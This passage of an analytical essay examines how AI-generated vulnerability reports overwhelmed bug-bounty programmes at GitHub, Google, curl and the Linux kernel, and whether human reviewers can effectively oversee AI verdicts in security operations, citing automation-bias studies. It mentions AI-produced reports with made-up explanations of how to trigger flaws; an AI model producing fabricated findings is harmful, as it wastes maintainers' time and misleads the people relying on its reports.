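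The boundary is less clear for tools that monitor the grid's physical operation. The Commission treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in operating data to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns. It excludes a very similar system that sends the anomalies it finds to a human operator for checking, because that system only "enriches" the operator's decision. Having a person check the output can therefore help exempt a system from the rules on human oversight. The Commission also excludes a system that predicts outages, and points out that a false warning would not cause an outage. It does not discuss missed warnings, though it notes that the system is only one of several safeguards.

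The Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications in May 2026. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes them as non-binding but expects authorities to use them as a benchmark. A security tool might also be high-risk if, for example, an employer uses it to evaluate its staff's behaviour.

None of these duties apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and employment, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Evidence of how Article 14 affects reviewers' accuracy won't be available before then.

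### Making the reporter check first

Projects that receive vulnerability reports have a practical reason to make reporters check their findings first. A reporter who spent one hour testing a false finding could have saved the curl team up to 12 hours of work.

GitHub tightened the terms of its bug bounty in 2026. Reports now need a working proof of concept that shows a real security impact. Researchers may use AI, but they have to validate its output before submitting it, and GitHub holds "the human researcher" accountable for the report's accuracy. GitHub closes reports of anything on its published list of ineligible findings, which can lower the researcher's reputation score on HackerOne.

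Requiring a proof of concept will not eliminate one common type of bad report. GitHub often receives reports of attacks that work only if a user chooses to trust malicious content, for example by downloading a hostile project and running its code. Many of these reports describe the behaviour accurately, and a script could demonstrate it, but GitHub rejects them because it considers the decision to trust the content the user's responsibility. The curl team has the same problem with reports of documented behaviour.

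The Linux kernel project already required a reproducer (a way to trigger the bug and confirm that it happens) and a reporter who could discuss the findings. It added a section on AI-assisted reports with Linux 7.1 in May 2026, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. The project tells reporters to test the reproducer thoroughly, propose and test a fix, and leave out speculation about what an attacker might do. It also asks them to have the AI read the project's threat model. Maintainers may ignore reports that don't meet these conditions.

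Requiring reporters to discuss their findings is an imperfect test of whether anyone has understood the report, because a reporter can paste the maintainers' questions into a chatbot.

The kernel documentation also states that a bug that cannot be reproduced is not exploitable, and so is not a security bug. That may be a sensible definition, but the known flaws that ULYSSES could not exploit showed that one person's failure to reproduce a bug does not prove that nobody can. The new section makes a more cautious claim, that a missing reproducer should make people seriously question the report.

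Google first demanded stricter proof for some bug reports, then partly shut down its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program. The program pays between $100 and $31,337 for flaws in projects such as the Go programming language, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. In March 2026 Google began requiring "higher-quality proof" for some reports, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service. The rule quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) concerns proof, although the article presents it as a ban on AI-generated reports.

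Some of the reports that led to the March rule contained made-up explanations of how to trigger a flaw, and others described real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026). On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Help Net Security, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the software, and has promised an update in early 2027.

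### What happened after the rules changed

Less than seven months after Google began requiring proof, the number of invalid reports was unmanageable. GitHub (2026) said its queue was still growing in July, after it had tightened its terms. But neither company has published how many reports it received before and after its change, or how many were valid, so the queues might have grown even faster without the new rules. The Linux kernel project has not published such figures either. Curl's confirmation rate recovered after it stopped paying for reports, but AI models were improving at the same time.

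Other changes in 2026 make simple comparisons unreliable. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* states that most were false or low-quality. Reports of serious, real flaws also jumped. In June, 21 organisations reported about 1,500 vulnerabilities rated High or Critical, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI in The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. A longer queue may therefore contain more false reports, more correct ones, or both.

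Even perfect checking by reporters would not give maintainers more time to fix real flaws. HackerOne cited the imbalance between finding flaws and fixing them when it paused payments from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people who find flaws in open-source software. Node.js, one of the projects it supported, still accepts and triages reports but no longer pays for them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

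A rule can also appear successful while it discards real flaws. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, 15 of them valid, and each takes 45 minutes to review. A proof requirement then keeps out 60 of the false reports and three of the valid ones:

| Invented example | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 100 | 37 |
| Valid reports | 15 | 12 |
| Share that are valid | 15% | 32% |
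| Hours of review | 75 | 28 |

The share of valid reports more than doubles, and the remaining 12 valid reports wait in a much shorter queue. If the project published only that share, nobody would know about the three lost vulnerabilities. The project could measure both effects by applying the rule to a random half of new reporters while reviewing every report.

### The cost to careful researchers

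Stricter intake can help skilled researchers by shortening the queue, and GitHub promises them faster responses. It also makes some of them prove themselves first. Since 27 July, GitHub has paid members of an invitation-only group several times as much as everyone else for a flaw of the same severity:

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
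| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

One way to qualify is to find two High-severity flaws. A newcomer earns $10,000 for the pair, while an invited researcher would earn $40,000. Before the change, a Critical finding in the public programme paid at least $20,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

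People without a good enough record on HackerOne may make up to four submissions while they establish one. If each of a newcomer's reports has a 50% chance of being valid, there is about a 6% chance that all four are invalid. If that chance is only 15%, which is curl's long-run average, the figure rises to about 52%. The limit should stop far more careless reporters than careful ones, but it will shut out some good researchers who have an unlucky start. A careless reporter may also be able to open another account.

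Researchers who use AI well face a different problem at the Linux kernel project. They must treat the bug as public but withhold the reproducer, since attackers could use it. They say only that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately. This protects users, but a maintainer who reads the public report can't immediately run the test that would show whether the bug is real. A correct report may also go unread if it is too long or full of formatting. The project asks people to report privately when they are unsure whether a bug is a security issue, because it would rather triage a doubtful report than miss a real vulnerability.

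At Google, a researcher who finds a real flaw in an affected project can look for another reward programme that covers it, or write an improvement and apply for a patch reward. Closing one route does little about the flaws that Google's own AI finds. GrapheneOS, an outside project that develops a security-focused version of Android, claims that internal and external AI discoveries have "completely overwhelmed" Google and are affecting how it handles Android security fixes. It gives no figures on delays.

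The published terms and announcements do not show how long correct reports wait or how many of them the programmes reject. A programme could estimate how many correct reports it rejects by re-examining a random sample of rejected reports.

### Can people do what the rules require?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight they require. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause.

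A SOC could shift blame in this way without intending to. An analyst who spends 1.8 minutes on each email, the pace in Microsoft's trial, can review 250 "harmless" verdicts in a 7.5-hour shift. If 1% of those verdicts are wrong and the analyst misses 46% of those attacks, as analysts in the trial did, they will approve about one attack per shift. The record will show the analyst's name beside each mistake, even though someone else chose the agent, set the workload and decided to show the agent's verdict first.

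Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. A company could gather similar evidence by planting known errors and measuring how many its analysts catch before it relies on them to supervise an AI agent.

His conclusion about people's ability is too broad for some security work. Many of the policies concern judgments that an official cannot test on the spot, such as whether a defendant is likely to commit another crime. A maintainer, however, can often test a vulnerability report by running the proof of concept. Even in Microsoft's trial, where analysts had no such test, they corrected half of the planted errors, though that may be too few for a company that relies on review as its main protection.

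Evidence also suggests that people check more carefully when they are accountable for being right. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not. This result supports holding reviewers responsible for accuracy, but not judging them by how many tickets they close.

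Accountability may be harder to impose on professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that telling pilots they were accountable had no measurable effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This does not prove that the feeling improved their performance, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may already expect to answer for their mistakes, so telling them they are accountable may add little.

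These experiments support making a named person answerable for a security decision, if that person has the time, evidence and authority to overrule the AI. A named reviewer can explain the decision later and learn from its outcome. When responsibility is shared, each person may assume that someone else has checked. But a reviewer who expects blame for missed attacks and none for false alarms has a reason to escalate almost everything, so any assessment of the reviewer has to count both kinds of error.

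The reviewer can share responsibility for the result with others. An analyst could be responsible for examining the decisive evidence in each case, and the SOC manager for the team's measured catch rate and for keeping the workload low enough that analysts can do these checks.
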